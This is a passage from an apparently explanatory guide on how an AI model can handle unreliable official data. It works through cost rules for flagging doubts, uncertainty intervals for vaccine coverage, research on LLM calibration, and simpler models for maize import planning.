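Suppose that an overflow would spoil $55,000 worth of vaccine and that renting a second store would cost $15,000. An early warning then saves L = $40,000. If the check costs $500 in staff time, a flag is worthwhile when p is above 500 ÷ 40,000 = 0.0125, or 1 in 80. The assistant should therefore flag a fault with p = 0.1, which has an expected cost of $4,000, but not one with p = 0.005, which has an expected cost of $200.

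The cost rule usually gives the same answer as the threshold test. If the range of plus or minus 20 percent is a 95% interval, p is about 0.2 for the report of 46,000 doses and 0.001 for the report of 38,000, so the expected losses are about $8,000 and $40. If the same range is an 80% interval, the expected loss for the 38,000 report is about $860, and the assistant should flag it even though the range stops short of 50,000. When their answers differ, the cost rule is the better guide because it includes the cost of an overflow.

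The assistant will rarely know p well, but it often doesn't need to. An estimate of 0.1 could be almost eight times too high without changing the decision.

The threshold of 0.0125 for p holds only if the officer reads the flag, the check reveals the truth, and there is still time to change the plan. If the chance that all three happen is one in four, the expected benefit falls to a quarter, and p has to exceed 0.05. The rule also leaves out the effect of each flag on later ones. An officer who reads many needless flags will start to skip them. If one more needless flag makes the officer 1 percentage point less likely to read later flags worth $40,000 in total, it costs $900 rather than $500.

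In some situations the rule gives the wrong answer unless the assistant adjusts it:

- Small faults can add up. Ten independent faults with p = 0.01 each fall below the cut-off of 0.0125, but the chance that at least one of them changes the plan is nearly 10 percent, with an expected loss of about $3,800. The assistant should apply the rule to all ten together and cover them in one flag.
- The officer pays c, but children without vaccine bear much of the loss. L has to include harm to them, and where the assistant can't put a price on that harm, it should lean towards flagging.
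- A fault may be too small to matter in one district and still matter nationally. An expected loss of $200 in each of DR Congo's 519 health zones comes to more than $100,000, and the ministry only needs to hear about it once. The assistant could suggest that the officer pass it on.
- If the officer asks whether coverage is really 99 percent, the assistant should answer honestly whatever p × L is.

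### When better data are worth waiting for

The value of information is what a decision-maker gains, on average, by learning something before deciding. For the 46,000 doses, the probability p that the true need exceeds 50,000 is about 0.2. Renting the second store costs $15,000, while not renting it costs 0.2 × $55,000 = $11,000 on average, so without more data the officer should not rent. An officer who could learn the true need before deciding would rent only in the 20 percent of cases where the second store is needed, at an average cost of 0.2 × $15,000 = $3,000. Knowing the true need is therefore worth $11,000 − $3,000 = $8,000.

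That equals p × L, so the cost rule is a value-of-information calculation in which c is the cost of finding out. The two are equal only while the default plan leaves out the second store. Once p exceeds 27 percent (15,000 ÷ 55,000), renting is cheaper on average, and better data can only save unnecessary rent. At p = 0.5, the information is worth $7,500, although p × L would be $20,000. In that case, the assistant should include the second store in the plan and mention that a count of infants might show that the district doesn't need it.

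Real counts are imperfect. Suppose a quick count in a sample of villages would detect 80 percent of the cases in which the district needs the second store, and would falsely indicate a need in 10 percent of the cases in which it doesn't. Following its result would cost $5,800 on average in rent and spoiled vaccine. The count is therefore worth $11,000 − $5,800 = $5,200. If it costs $3,000, it is worth doing as long as the delay costs less than $2,200.

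The officer should almost never delay this year's order for a new census, because the results would arrive too late. A village count that takes three weeks may well be worth waiting for. The officer can also order part of the vaccine now and the rest after the count, which avoids most of the harm from the delay.

### When to ask the user first

Sometimes the quickest way to get better data is to ask the officer. It makes sense to ask before planning when the officer can answer at once and the possible answers lead to very different plans. If 20 of 100 clinics have blank cells for December, the assistant might ask whether a blank means no report or no doses. There is little point in asking whether the census is accurate, because the officer probably doesn't know. OpenAI advises models to turn trivial questions into stated assumptions that the user can correct, and to ask and start work at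 the same time where they can. The assistant could draft the order assuming the blanks are missing reports, and also give the total that would apply if they mean no doses.

An assistant that can place the order itself needs to be more careful. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that under the October 2026 Spec, the model should disclose its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or costly. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. By the same logic, an agent could draft an order from a doubtful infant total without asking, but should check with the officer before sending it to the supplier.

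### Matching the response to the fault

Once the assistant knows that a doubt matters, which of the four responses fits depends largely on the kind of fault. The table below is a starting point.

| Fault | Low stakes: the plan stays the same, or p × L is below c | High stakes: the plan could change, and p × L is above c |
|---|---|---|
| Random error in clinic figures | Use the total as it stands | Simpler model, such as a three-year average, with an interval for the random error |
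| Missing reports | One line on how the plan fills the gaps | Flag naming the missing clinics; wider interval |
| Old population total | One line giving its source and year | Flag; wider interval, extended furthest in the likelier direction |
| Omitted settlements | One line on which areas the table includes | Flag; no precise outreach figure until someone counts a sample |
| Signs of deliberate misreporting | Use an independent figure if there is one | Flag describing the mismatch, not the motive; interval extended in the direction opposite to the suspected exaggeration |
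| Conflicting sources and no way to choose | Use one and name it | No precise number; a plan in stages |

The table lists a simpler model only for random error. A detailed forecast tends to fit the noise in each clinic's figures, and averaging removes much of that noise. Averaging does not remove systematic error, which calls for a flag, a wider interval or an outside source.

Most of the low-stakes cells contain a single line about an assumption. The officer can read it in a few seconds and correct any mistake, so it easily passes the cost rule, even where a prominent flag with a request to check would not.

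### Should an assistant second-guess a ministry?

An official could reasonably conclude that the assistant should use the health ministry's figures and keep its doubts to itself. The ministry knows the country, has the legal authority to set official figures, and is accountable for them. The assistant may have seen only one table, and models often misjudge tables. If assistants in different districts each adjusted the infant total in their own way, the district orders would no longer match the national budget.

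These are good reasons against replacing the official figure, but they are weaker reasons against flagging a doubt about it, because a flag leaves the figure in place. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's October 2026 Spec similarly lets the model raise consequences the user has overlooked, but not treat its guess about the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. Suppose the ministry's total for the district is 10,000 infants and recent counts elsewhere suggest the number is 38 percent higher, or 13,800. The assistant can base the vaccine order on 10,000, show what 13,800 would require, and propose a reserve that the officer releases if a local count confirms the higher number. It should not order for 13,800 without telling the officer.

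Official bodies also question their own figures, as the Kinshasa count and the British statistics office's advice on payroll data show, so an assistant that passes on such doubts is hardly defying them. The objection is strongest when the assistant has only a general impression that the country's data are poor, but then it has no grounds to flag the figures anyway.

### What if the user already knows?

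An experienced officer may find the flags tiresome and a waste of time, because people who work with clinic returns every month usually know the data's weaknesses better than an AI assistant does. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to treat users as intelligent adults, which counts against repeating the obvious.

The cost rule can account for this. If there is a 90 percent chance that the officer already knows about a fault and has allowed for it, only 10 percent of p × L is at stake. With p = 0.1 and L = $40,000, that is $400, which is less than the $500 cost of the flag. If the chance is 50 percent, $2,000 is at stake and the flag is worthwhile.

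But the officer may know that the data are poor without knowing how that affects this plan. For example, the officer may know that the census is old but not have noticed that a 9 percent error would overfill the cold store. The plan may also go to a finance office that has never seen the clinic returns.

An officer may also write "I know the infant total is too low" in the request. The assistant can then leave out the flag, but it still has to allow for the uncounted infants in the order. If the officer has considered the point and wants the official total anyway, both companies' rules favour doing as they ask, and the assistant should not repeat the doubt on every page of the plan.

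## Widening intervals: a vaccine plan from health ministry figures

Suppose a provincial health officer asks an assistant to draft next year's outreach budget. The ministry's figures show 100,000 infants in the province, with 5,000 in each of its 20 districts. Clinics reported giving 96,000 of these infants the third dose of DTP vaccine, but a household survey of the same children put third-dose coverage at 78 percent, give or take 4 points. About 22,000 infants missed the third dose according to the survey, compared with 4,000 according to the clinics.

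These numbers are invented, though gaps of this size are common in real data. The doubt changes the plan, because outreach for 22,000 children costs far more than outreach for 4,000. Widening the range around 4,000 isn't enough, since even a range of 0 to 12,000 would exclude the survey's figure. The assistant also has to shift the range upward.

### How coverage figures go wrong

Most countries use what WHO's *Immunization Analysis and Insights* calls the administrative method, which divides doses given by the estimated size of the target group. Here that gives 96,000 ÷ 100,000 = 96 percent. Errors in the two numbers can compound. If clinics overstate doses by 10 percent and the population total is 10 percent too low, reported coverage is 1.1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.22 times the true figure. A true 78 percent then appears as 95 percent, so two fairly ordinary errors could explain almost the whole gap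 in this province.

In South Africa's Eastern Cape, the 24 sub-districts reported that between 46.3 and 133.9 percent of infants were fully immunized, with five reporting more than 100 percent. In *Strengthening health systems through improved reliability of health information*, Jamin, Kaposhi and colleagues (2014) audited eight facilities in the sub-district with the lowest reported rate and eight in the one with the highest. They compared four months of the facilities' reports with hand counts of the children in the clinics' registers. The facilities in the lowest sub-district had reported 378 fully immunized infants, compared with 363 in the registers, while those in the highest had reported 2,539, compared with 380.

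The audit also reversed the ranking. Average coverage in the registers was 31 percent at facilities in the sub-district ranked worst in the reports and 24.9 percent at those in the one ranked best, so an outreach budget based on the reports would have favoured the wrong place. But most of the facilities had gone for long periods without registers, and staff often filled them in poorly, so some of the 2,159 missing children may have received their vaccines without a proper record.

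Errors can also enter after a clinic has sent its report. Auditors calculate an accuracy ratio by dividing the doses in a clinic's own records by the doses in the report, so a ratio below 100 percent means over-reporting. For the third dose of pentavalent vaccine, which includes DTP, 60 facilities in Enugu State, Nigeria, had a median ratio of 100 percent in their monthly reports for 2020, and the middle half ranged from 98.5 to 103.6 percent. In the national database, the median for the same facilities was 88 percent, and the middle half ranged from 38 to 201 percent. About half of the facilities' figures in the database were too high, and over a third were too low. These errors partly cancel in a state total, but they make any one clinic's figure almost useless.

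Audits in other countries mostly found overstatement too. According to WHO's *Report of the SAGE Working Group* (2019), written for the organisation's vaccine advisers, only a fifth to a third of the countries evaluated had consistent dose counts. About a third over-reported moderately and another third considerably. Population totals were often out of date. In one review the report describes, 87 percent of districts had used the same total for several years.

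Coverage can also exceed 100 percent even when every record is correct. In the Santiago region of Chile, one in five children received vaccines outside their home district. WHO reports that district coverage ranged from 29 to 325 percent when officials counted children by where they were vaccinated, and from 79 to 140 percent when they counted them by where they lived. The assistant should ask whether children cross district lines for vaccines before it treats coverage above 100 percent as a sign of invented doses.

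### Comparing the reports with surveys

In *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage*, Dolan and MacNeil (2017) compared countries' administrative figures with 71 national surveys of the same age groups. The administrative figure was typically 26 to 30 points higher than the survey's for five vaccines or doses, including the third DTP dose, which had a median gap of 27 points.

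That similarity suggests that staff did not inflate the figures mainly to earn donor payments, which were at one time tied to the third DTP dose. If they had, the gap for that dose should have been larger. A population total that is too low would raise the calculated coverage for every vaccine, which fits the pattern better but doesn't prove that population totals were the main cause.

The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Dolan and MacNeil counted only doses that a vaccination card confirmed. Many families lose the card. After Nigeria's 2015 measles campaign, officials reported 104 percent coverage while a survey found 80.4 percent, according to Omoleke and Tadesse (2017), in *A pilot study of routine immunization data quality*. The survey's figure included doses that parents remembered. By cards alone, coverage was 58 percent, which would have almost doubled the gap from about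 24 to 46 points. (These were campaign doses, and cards may be a worse record of campaigns than of routine visits.)

A survey of the province that counted only doses recorded on cards could easily miss 18 points of coverage, so the officer should confirm that the 78 percent includes remembered doses before the assistant relies on it. Surveys usually cover children aged 12 to 23 months, so a 2025 survey mostly describes children who were infants in 2024, and the assistant should compare it with the 2024 reports.

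A more recent comparison looks more favourable. Countdown to 2030's *Childhood Immunization Coverage and Inequalities in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025) examined clinic data from 26 countries and scored their quality on measures such as completeness, consistency and extreme values. The median score was 81 percent in 2020 and 79 percent in 2024. Coverage estimates from the clinic data were mostly within 10 percentage points of the survey estimates.

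But the analysts first corrected the clinic data for missing reports and outliers. They then chose among several population totals partly by checking which gave coverage closest to the surveys, so some of the agreement came from that choice. The results show that corrected data can be useful, but they don't give the officer a reason to trust an uncorrected 96 percent. A high completeness score is also weak evidence of accuracy. Countdown to 2030 names DR Congo as a benchmark for complete reporting, yet the country's records produced the implausible 99 percent coverage for 2025.

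### How WHO and UNICEF choose a figure

WHO and UNICEF publish a coverage estimate for each country, vaccine and year. They start from the country's reported coverage and from surveys that meet minimum quality criteria, then consider circumstances such as vaccine shortages and changes in the vaccination schedule (WHO, 2025). They combine these sources using written rules, with exceptions. They estimate that 85 percent of the world's infants, or 110 million, received three DTP doses in 2025, according to WHO's *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026).

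*Defining & assessing the quality, usability, and utilization of immunization data* (Bloland and MacNeil, 2019) describes the result as a "best guess". That guess comes with a subjective grade of confidence in the sources but no interval. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation publishes model-based estimates with 95% intervals, which are easier to plan with.

If the assistant finds a WHO/UNICEF estimate of 78 percent for the province's country, it should not count this as a third source that confirms the survey, because the estimate may be the survey's own figure. Bloland and MacNeil point out that even agreement between separate sources can mislead, because both may be wrong in the same direction.

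Surveys have faults too. Parents forget doses, interviewers can't reach some areas, and an old census gives an outdated list of households to sample from. WHO also mentions pairs of surveys done within a year of each other in the same country that gave substantially different results. The usual margin of error covers only chance differences in which households were visited. If the province's survey has a 95% margin of plus or minus 4 points, the 80% margin for chance alone is about 2.6 points. Using the full 4 points as an 80% margin leaves room for about 3 points of other error, which seems reasonable for a good survey but too little for a poor one.

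### Fewer surveys to check against

The best-known surveys of this kind are the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* describes as an independent check on official records. The United States paid for most of the programme until February 2025. It then ended a $236.8 million contract due to run until 2029, halting more than two dozen surveys, according to Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*.

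The programme has survived in a smaller form. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) reports that the Gates Foundation gave $39 million and Bloomberg Philanthropies $4 million, and that 15 surveys were under way in May 2026. The DHS Program says the Gates grant also keeps its website and past data available for free. That grant ends in 2028, and a United Nations task force plans to report on long-term solutions in March 2027.

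Other surveys have lost money too. The same task force asked statistical offices in 130 low- and middle-income countries about budget cuts. Of the 68 that replied, 45 had lost funding since January 2025, which affected 181 surveys. About one in six was cancelled and three in ten were delayed, according to *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025), by the Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys. Since only about half of the offices replied, the worldwide shares could be quite different.

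Assistants will therefore have to use older surveys more often, and should widen the interval to allow for changes in coverage since then. If the officer's survey were several years old and coverage could plausibly have changed by 3 points either way, the 4-point margin would become √(4² + 3²) = 5 points.

The cuts may also make population totals less accurate. PRB reports that the DHS supplied 57 percent of the under-five mortality data and 24 percent of the fertility data behind the United Nations' 2024 population estimates for the least developed countries. With fewer surveys, errors in the number of infants will be harder to notice.

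### An interval for the unreached children

The number of unreached children is the number of infants times the share without a third dose, or 100,000 × 0.22 = 22,000. Suppose the assistant judges that the infant total could be wrong by 10 percent either way, and treats both this range and the survey's 4-point margin as 80% intervals.

A 10 percent error in the infant total changes the answer by 2,200 children, and a 4-point error in coverage changes it by 4,000. If the two errors are independent, the assistant should combine them as √(2,200² + 4,000²) ≈ 4,600. The 80% interval is then about 17,400 to 26,600 children. Adding the two errors directly would give 6,200, but that assumes they always change the answer in the same direction.

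The alternative is to combine the extremes. At the low end, 90,000 infants with 82 percent coverage leaves 16,200 unreached. At the high end, 110,000 infants with 74 percent coverage leaves 28,600. If the errors are independent, this wider range has a roughly 92 percent chance of containing the true number, so calling it an 80 percent interval would be misleading.

The wider range is the right 80% interval when one cause produces both errors. For example, a census that misses new settlements makes the infant total too low. If the survey drew its households from the same census, it missed the children in those settlements too. Those children are probably less likely than others to have been vaccinated, which would make the survey's coverage estimate too high. Both errors lower the estimate of how many children are unvaccinated. The narrower range is better if the infant total comes from a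 recent count and the survey used its own up-to-date list of households.

Combining extremes also suits an officer who wants a worst case, but only if the errors cannot exceed 10 percent and 4 points. If those margins are 80% intervals, each error exceeds its margin one time in five.

The assistant should also check whether the interval can account for the reported doses. If the survey is right and the clinics did vaccinate 96,000 infants, the province has 96,000 ÷ 0.78 = 123,000 infants, and about 27,100 of them are unreached, which is outside the narrower range. If instead the infant total is right, the clinics overstated their doses by 18,000, or 23 percent. The earlier check of doses against stock is the quickest way to distinguish these explanations, because if the clinics received only 85,000 doses, they can't have given 96,000.

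The reports probably overstate coverage, so averaging the two coverage figures would carry half of that overstatement into the budget. The average would be 87 percent, which would put the number of unreached children at 13,000.

### Errors that districts share

As with the clinics' doses, the 10 percent errors in the districts' infant totals can be independent or shared by all 20 districts. If each district has 5,000 infants on its books, its error is 500 infants. If the errors are independent, the error in the provincial total is 500 × √20 ≈ 2,200 infants, or 2.2 percent. If all the districts share the same error, it is 500 × 20 = 10,000 infants, or 10 percent. Many cases fall in between. If half of the variance in each district's error is common to all of them, the provincial error is 7.2 percent, closer to the fully shared case.

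The assistant can usually tell whether the districts' errors are shared or independent by finding out how the ministry produced the totals. If the ministry applied one growth rate to an old census, the districts share most of their error. If health workers counted infants separately in each district, much of the error is independent, although a mistake in their common instructions would still affect every count. WHO notes that population estimates are more certain for the world than for single countries because countries' errors tend to offset each other. They would not offset if every country had made the same mistake.

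The difference matters little for the outreach budget. With a 2.2 percent population error, the interval for unreached children narrows only from 17,400 to 26,600 down to about 18,000 to 26,000, because most of the uncertainty comes from the survey. The difference matters much more for the vaccine order. Three doses for each of 100,000 infants is 300,000 doses, with a margin of 30,000 if the error is shared but only about 6,700 if it is independent.

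Whether the districts' errors are independent or shared also affects where to keep the reserve. If they are independent, some districts will need more vaccine than planned and others less, so one provincial reserve can be much smaller than 20 separate ones combined. If the error is shared, every district runs short at the same time and pooling saves nothing. When the assistant can't find out how the totals were produced, it is safer to assume a shared error, because a reserve that is too small does more harm than one that is too large.

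### Choosing the planning figure

The officer can't submit a budget for an interval of 17,400 to 26,600 children, so the budget uses a single number, called the planning figure. The middle of the interval is the best choice only when planning for too many children does as much harm as planning for too few.

Suppose each unused outreach place wastes $10, and each child who needs a place and doesn't get one costs $40 in later emergency vaccination. The assistant can start from a low number of places and keep adding one more as long as the chance that it will be needed is more than 1 in 5. At exactly 1 in 5, the expected saving equals the expected waste (0.2 × $40 = 0.8 × $10). The assistant should therefore stop at the 80th percentile of need, which is the number of places that has an 80 percent chance of being enough.

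The percentile is the cost of a shortage divided by the sum of the two costs, which here is 40 ÷ (40 + 10) = 0.8, or the 80th percentile. This is lower than the top of the 80% interval, which is the 90th percentile because the interval leaves out 10 percent at each end. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 80th percentile is about 25,000 children.

The expected costs of error, using the narrower interval, are as follows:

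| Number of children in the plan | Basis | Expected cost of error |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Clinic reports | $720,000 |
| 22,000 | Middle of the interval | $71,000 |
| 25,000 | 80th percentile | $50,000 |
| 26,600 | Top of the 80% interval | $54,000 |
| 28,600 | Highest combination of extremes | $68,000 |

Most of the benefit comes from no longer planning on 4,000. Moving from the middle of the interval to the 80th percentile saves another $21,000, a worthwhile but much smaller gain. Planning for the worst case costs almost as much as planning for the middle.

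The officer should decide how much worse a shortage is than a surplus, because that means weighing missed children against wasted money. A rough answer is good enough. If a shortage is twice as bad, the planning figure is about 23,500, and if it is nine times as bad, the figure is about 26,600. The assistant could assume it is four times as bad, state that assumption in the plan, and include the other two figures in case the officer disagrees.

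### Why the model should not guess the interval

Models have a poor record when asked directly for an 80% interval, although asking would be quicker. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, built a test called FermiEval from school science competition questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten, and the models gave an interval for each at a stated level of confidence.

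On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the true answer only 65 percent of the time. Asking for higher confidence barely raised this hit rate. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, it was 63 percent at 90% confidence, 59 percent at 95% and 64 percent at 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it had access to only part of its range of possible answers, so its intervals leave out the extremes. This is a hypothesis, but it fits a hit rate that stops rising as the requested confidence increases.

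FermiEval mainly tested small models that are now well out of date, on questions that came with no data. Tests of newer models in 2026 asked for the model's confidence in an answer rather than for a range. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open mathematical conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It estimated its chance of success at 62 percent on average, and it settled about 10 percent. Letting the model choose the problems probably widened the gap, because it would tend to pick those whose difficulty it had underestimated.

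Doubling every range a model gives, as these results might suggest, would make some good estimates needlessly vague. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones.

Conformal adjustment is a better method because it sets the amount of widening from past errors. Suppose a model gave intervals for the number of infants in nine districts that later held a count. The assistant measures how far each count fell outside its interval, using a negative number if it fell inside. In ascending order, the results might be −300, −200, −100, 50, 100, 300, 400, 600 and 1,500 infants, so only three of the nine intervals contained the count. For an 80% interval, the assistant multiplies 0.8 by 10, which is one more than the number of districts, and takes the eighth result, 600. It then extends each new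 interval by 600 at both ends, so 4,800 to 5,600 becomes 4,200 to 6,200.

Widening the intervals this way brought all the models in FermiEval's main test close to their stated hit rates. At the 99 percent level, it also more than halved the models' combined penalty for misses and needless width. The method works even if a model's original intervals are bad, although they then need more widening.

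For a 99% interval, the method needs at least 99 past cases with known answers. FermiEval used 500 questions for this purpose, but health ministries rarely have that many reliable counts. The new case also has to resemble the old ones. If the nine counted districts were all cities, their errors are a poor guide to the error in a remote district where nobody has counted infants since the census.

For the officer's budget, the assistant should therefore calculate the interval in code from the survey's margin and the doubt about the infant total. The 10 percent is still the model's judgement and could be overconfident. Using the 18 percent gap from the Kenyan comparison instead widens the interval to about 16,400 to 27,600, but raises the 80th percentile only from 25,000 to 25,700. The budget therefore depends little on this guess, but the vaccine order's margin would grow from 30,000 to 54,000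 doses.

### Why widening suits this case

Widening the interval is useful here because the survey limits how wrong the reports can be, which keeps the range narrow enough to support a single budget. From the reports alone, the assistant would know that 4,000 was probably too low, but not whether the true number was closer to 10,000 or 40,000. An interval that wide would hardly help the officer, and the assistant would need other ways to set bounds, such as those in the later case of a tax plan for the informal economy.

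The typical gap between reports and surveys is a poor substitute for a survey of the province. Subtracting the 27-point median gap from 96 percent would give 69 percent coverage and 31,000 unreached children, a number above even the wider range. The median describes many countries over several years, and this province may not be typical.

The assistant trusts a survey of a few thousand households over reports from every clinic in the province because having more records reduces only random error, and the clinics' most likely errors are ones they share. An official who objected to this would have a stronger case if the survey were old, had counted only vaccination cards or had skipped some districts. The assistant should then widen the survey's margin of error or, if the problem is serious enough, stop using the survey to set the budget.

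If clinics overstate their doses by about the same share every month, a sudden fall in the reported number is still a sign of trouble, as Bloland and MacNeil note. The reports are less reliable for deciding which districts need outreach most, as the reversed ranking in the Eastern Cape shows. Surveys rarely include enough households in each district to settle that either.

The plan can allow for this by releasing the budget in two parts. The officer would ask for 25,000 outreach places and assign 17,400 now, since the true need has about a 90 percent chance of exceeding that number. The officer would hold the other 7,600 until health workers have counted infants and checked vaccination cards in a few villages in each district. The early places could go first to districts with known gaps, such as recent measles outbreaks or settlements missing from the clinics' maps, rather than to those with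 the lowest reported coverage.

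## Choosing a simpler model: a food import plan from crop surveys

In the vaccine plan, a household survey kept the interval narrow enough for a single budget. Food ministries rarely have such a good check on their harvest figures, and an import plan depends on a small difference between two large numbers. Say an official asks an assistant in April how much maize to import before the lean season, the months before the next harvest when families' stores run low. The country needs 3.0 million tonnes, and a preliminary crop survey puts this year's harvest at 2.8 million, which leaves a gap of 0.2 million. If the survey could be wrong by 10 percent either way, the harvest is between 2.52 and 3.08 million tonnes. The country may need to import up to 0.48 million tonnes, or it may have up to 0.08 million to spare.

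The official has also uploaded yields, plot sizes, rainfall and fertiliser use for 36 districts, and wants a model that uses all of these data. A model that leaves out most of them may well give a better plan, depending on how the surveyors got the figures.

### How surveyors measure a harvest

Most surveys ask farmers how much they harvested and how big their plots are. Few smallholders have documents that give a plot's area. *Cheaper, Faster, and More Than Good Enough* (Carletto, Gourlay and colleagues, 2017) reports that in Malawi, Niger, Tanzania and Uganda, farmers overstated the area of plots under half an acre by at least 90 percent on average, and understated the area of the largest plots. Enumerators can instead walk around each plot with a GPS device. In Ethiopia this took 14 minutes a plot, compared with 57 for the traditional compass and rope. But enumerators often skip distant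 plots. It is not unusual for a survey to lack GPS areas for 20 to 30 percent of its plots, and these plots differ systematically from the rest.

The main alternative to asking farmers how much they harvested is crop cutting, in which an enumerator marks out a small square at random in the plot, harvests it and weighs the grain. *Eyes in the Sky, Boots on the Ground* (Lobell, Azzari and colleagues, 2019) compared the two methods on maize plots in eastern Uganda, where enumerators also harvested nearly half of the plots completely. Farmers reported an average of 1.83 tonnes per hectare, while crop cuts gave 0.73 and the full harvests 0.68.

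The crop cuts explained only about a quarter of the variation in full harvests from plot to plot, but their average was nearly right, so their error was mostly random. The farmers' reports had almost no correlation with the crop cuts (0.04), and their average was far too high, so interviewing more farmers would not have helped. A few tiny plots account for much of the excess. Of the 11 reports above 5 tonnes per hectare, 8 came from plots smaller than 0.05 hectares. The median report was 0.78 tonnes, compared with 0.60 for the crop cuts. Large plots count for more in a national total, so farmers' reports would probably overstate the total by less than the averages suggest.

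Satellites can also estimate yields. On single-crop plots of at least 0.1 hectares, a model based on satellite images explained 55 percent of the variation in full harvests, while crop cuts explained 47 percent. Without one unusual field, the satellite model explained 43 percent. Nearly half of the plots in the study were smaller than 0.1 hectares. *Scalable Vision-Guided Crop Yield Estimation* (2025) notes that such substitutes for ground measurement often explain half or less of the variation in smallholders' yields.

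### Small plots and high yields

For decades, surveys in poor countries have found higher yields on small plots than on large ones, and some economists have cited this to argue for redistributing land. Better measurement has weakened or removed the pattern in several studies. *The inverse productivity size relationship* (Desiere, 2016) compared farmers' reports with crop cuts in Ethiopia. A plot twice as large yields about 19 percent less per hectare according to the reports, but about 7 percent more according to the crop cuts. Families put more work into small plots and harvest them more completely, which explains part of the difference. When Desiere allowed for labour, the 19 percent fell to about 11.

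The later journal version, Desiere and Jolliffe's *Land productivity and plot size* (2018), concludes that farmers over-report harvests on small plots and under-report them on large ones. Gourlay, Kilic and Lobell's *A new spin on an old debate* (2019) found the same pattern in Uganda, where small plots had higher yields in farmers' reports but not in crop cuts, full harvests or satellite estimates. The World Bank's *A new twist on the inverse scale-productivity relationship in African agriculture* attributes the over-reporting partly to rounding, farmers leaving out crop damage, and harvesting in several stages. *Revisiting the size–productivity relationship with imperfect measures of production and plot size* compared six measures of production with six measures of area and found that errors in the two together explained the whole pattern.

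This false pattern could make a detailed model overestimate the harvest, and leaving plot size out of the model prevents this error. If the detailed model had been trained on farmers' reports and plots were now 10 percent smaller, it would raise its yield estimate by about 3 percent. On a harvest of 2.8 million tonnes, that adds 0.09 million tonnes of grain that doesn't exist, nearly half of the import gap.

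### Several totals for one harvest

Malawi shows how far apart national totals can be. Jerven (2012), in *The Political Economy of Agricultural Statistics*, reports that the 2006/7 agricultural census put the maize harvest at 2.1 million tonnes, while the widely circulated figure was 3.4 million. Jerven (2013), in *Poor Numbers*, suggests that fertiliser subsidies inflated the larger figure. Farmers and agricultural officers applied for more vouchers than they were due, which created growth in the agriculture ministry's data. If the ministry had been right, food prices should have fallen, people should have eaten more, or the country should have exported a lot of maize. According to Jerven, none of this happened.

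Harvest estimates depend as much on the method of measurement as on the motives of the people reporting them. *A review of methods for estimating yield and production impacts* (Dorward and Chirwa, 2010) gives estimates of Malawi's main maize crop for 2008/9: 1.27 million tonnes from farmers' reports, 2.90 million from crop cuts in the same survey, and 3.09 million from the ministry. The plots with crop cuts may have been better managed than average, which would explain some of the difference.

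Farmers' reports were more than double the crop-cut estimates in Uganda but less than half in Malawi, so an assistant shouldn't apply a standard correction to them. It needs to find out which method produced the 2.8 million tonne estimate, and look for evidence from the country itself on whether that method overestimates or underestimates.

### How errors grow in a calculation

In the 1960s, the planner William Alonso worked out how errors like these carry through a model. His paper *The Quality of Data and the Choice and Design of Predictive Models* starts from a standard formula that multiplies each input's error by the amount the result changes when that input changes by one unit. If the errors are independent, the total error is the square root of the sum of the squares of these products, as in the vaccine plan. If the errors tend to move together, the formula has an extra term, which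 can make the total error much larger.

Adding numbers is fairly safe, because the error grows more slowly than the total. Subtracting is the most dangerous of the basic operations when the two numbers are close. In Alonso's example, 10 ± 1 minus 8 ± 1 is 2 ± 1.4, so errors of about 10 percent become an error of 70 percent. The maize harvest's error of 0.28 million tonnes is 10 percent of the harvest but 140 percent of the gap. The need for maize is uncertain too. If it could be wrong by 5 percent, or 0.15 million tonnes, the error in the gap is √(0.28² + 0.15²) = 0.32 million tonnes.

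Multiplying also adds to the relative error. If the harvest is estimated as 1.4 million hectares times 2.0 tonnes per hectare, with independent errors of 8 percent in the area and 6 percent in the yield, the harvest is uncertain by √(8² + 6²) = 10 percent. The assistant needs to know where the two figures came from, because an error in the area cancels if the yield is the farmers' reported harvest divided by that same area, but remains if the yield comes from crop cuts. Dorward and Chirwa found that farmers' estimates of area were about 30 percent higher than enumerators', so multiplying a correct crop-cut yield by the farmers' area would overstate the harvest by about 30 percent.

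The formula also shows which figure to improve first. Reducing the area's error by 1 percentage point lowers the harvest's error by about 0.8 points (8 ÷ 10), while reducing the yield's error by the same amount lowers the harvest's error by about 0.6. If both improvements cost the same, the ministry should spend its money on GPS measurement before more crop cuts.

Long calculations are riskier because errors carry over from each step to the next. If each step in an argument has an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that four in a row are right is 41 percent. Even a short calculation can magnify small errors in the data. Alonso projected a population 20 years ahead from two censuses that were each accurate to about 1 percent. The projected total was uncertain by 3.5 percent, and the projected increase by almost 40 percent.

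Alonso argues from this that poor data favour simpler models. A more detailed model describes the world better, but it also has more steps in which measurement errors can build up. Beyond some level of detail, the added error outweighs the better description, and with worse data this happens sooner. In Alonso's example, a crude model is off by 30 percent, and a model that multiplies five variables describes the world perfectly. If each variable has a 10 percent error, the perfect model is off by only 22 percent and is more accurate. In a country with worse data, where each variable has a 20 percent error, the perfect model is off by about 45 percent and the crude one by 40.

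Alonso chose these numbers as an illustration, and was not certain that the planning models of the time had become too complex for their data. Alonso advised building several simple models that together use all the data, and averaging them. Alonso puts the error of an average of four simple models at 23 percent, even though each has a 40 percent error, while a perfect model with all eight variables would be off by 28 percent. This works only if the simple models err independently. If all four shared the same 40 percent error, their average would still be off by about 41 percent.

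### Why district detail can hurt

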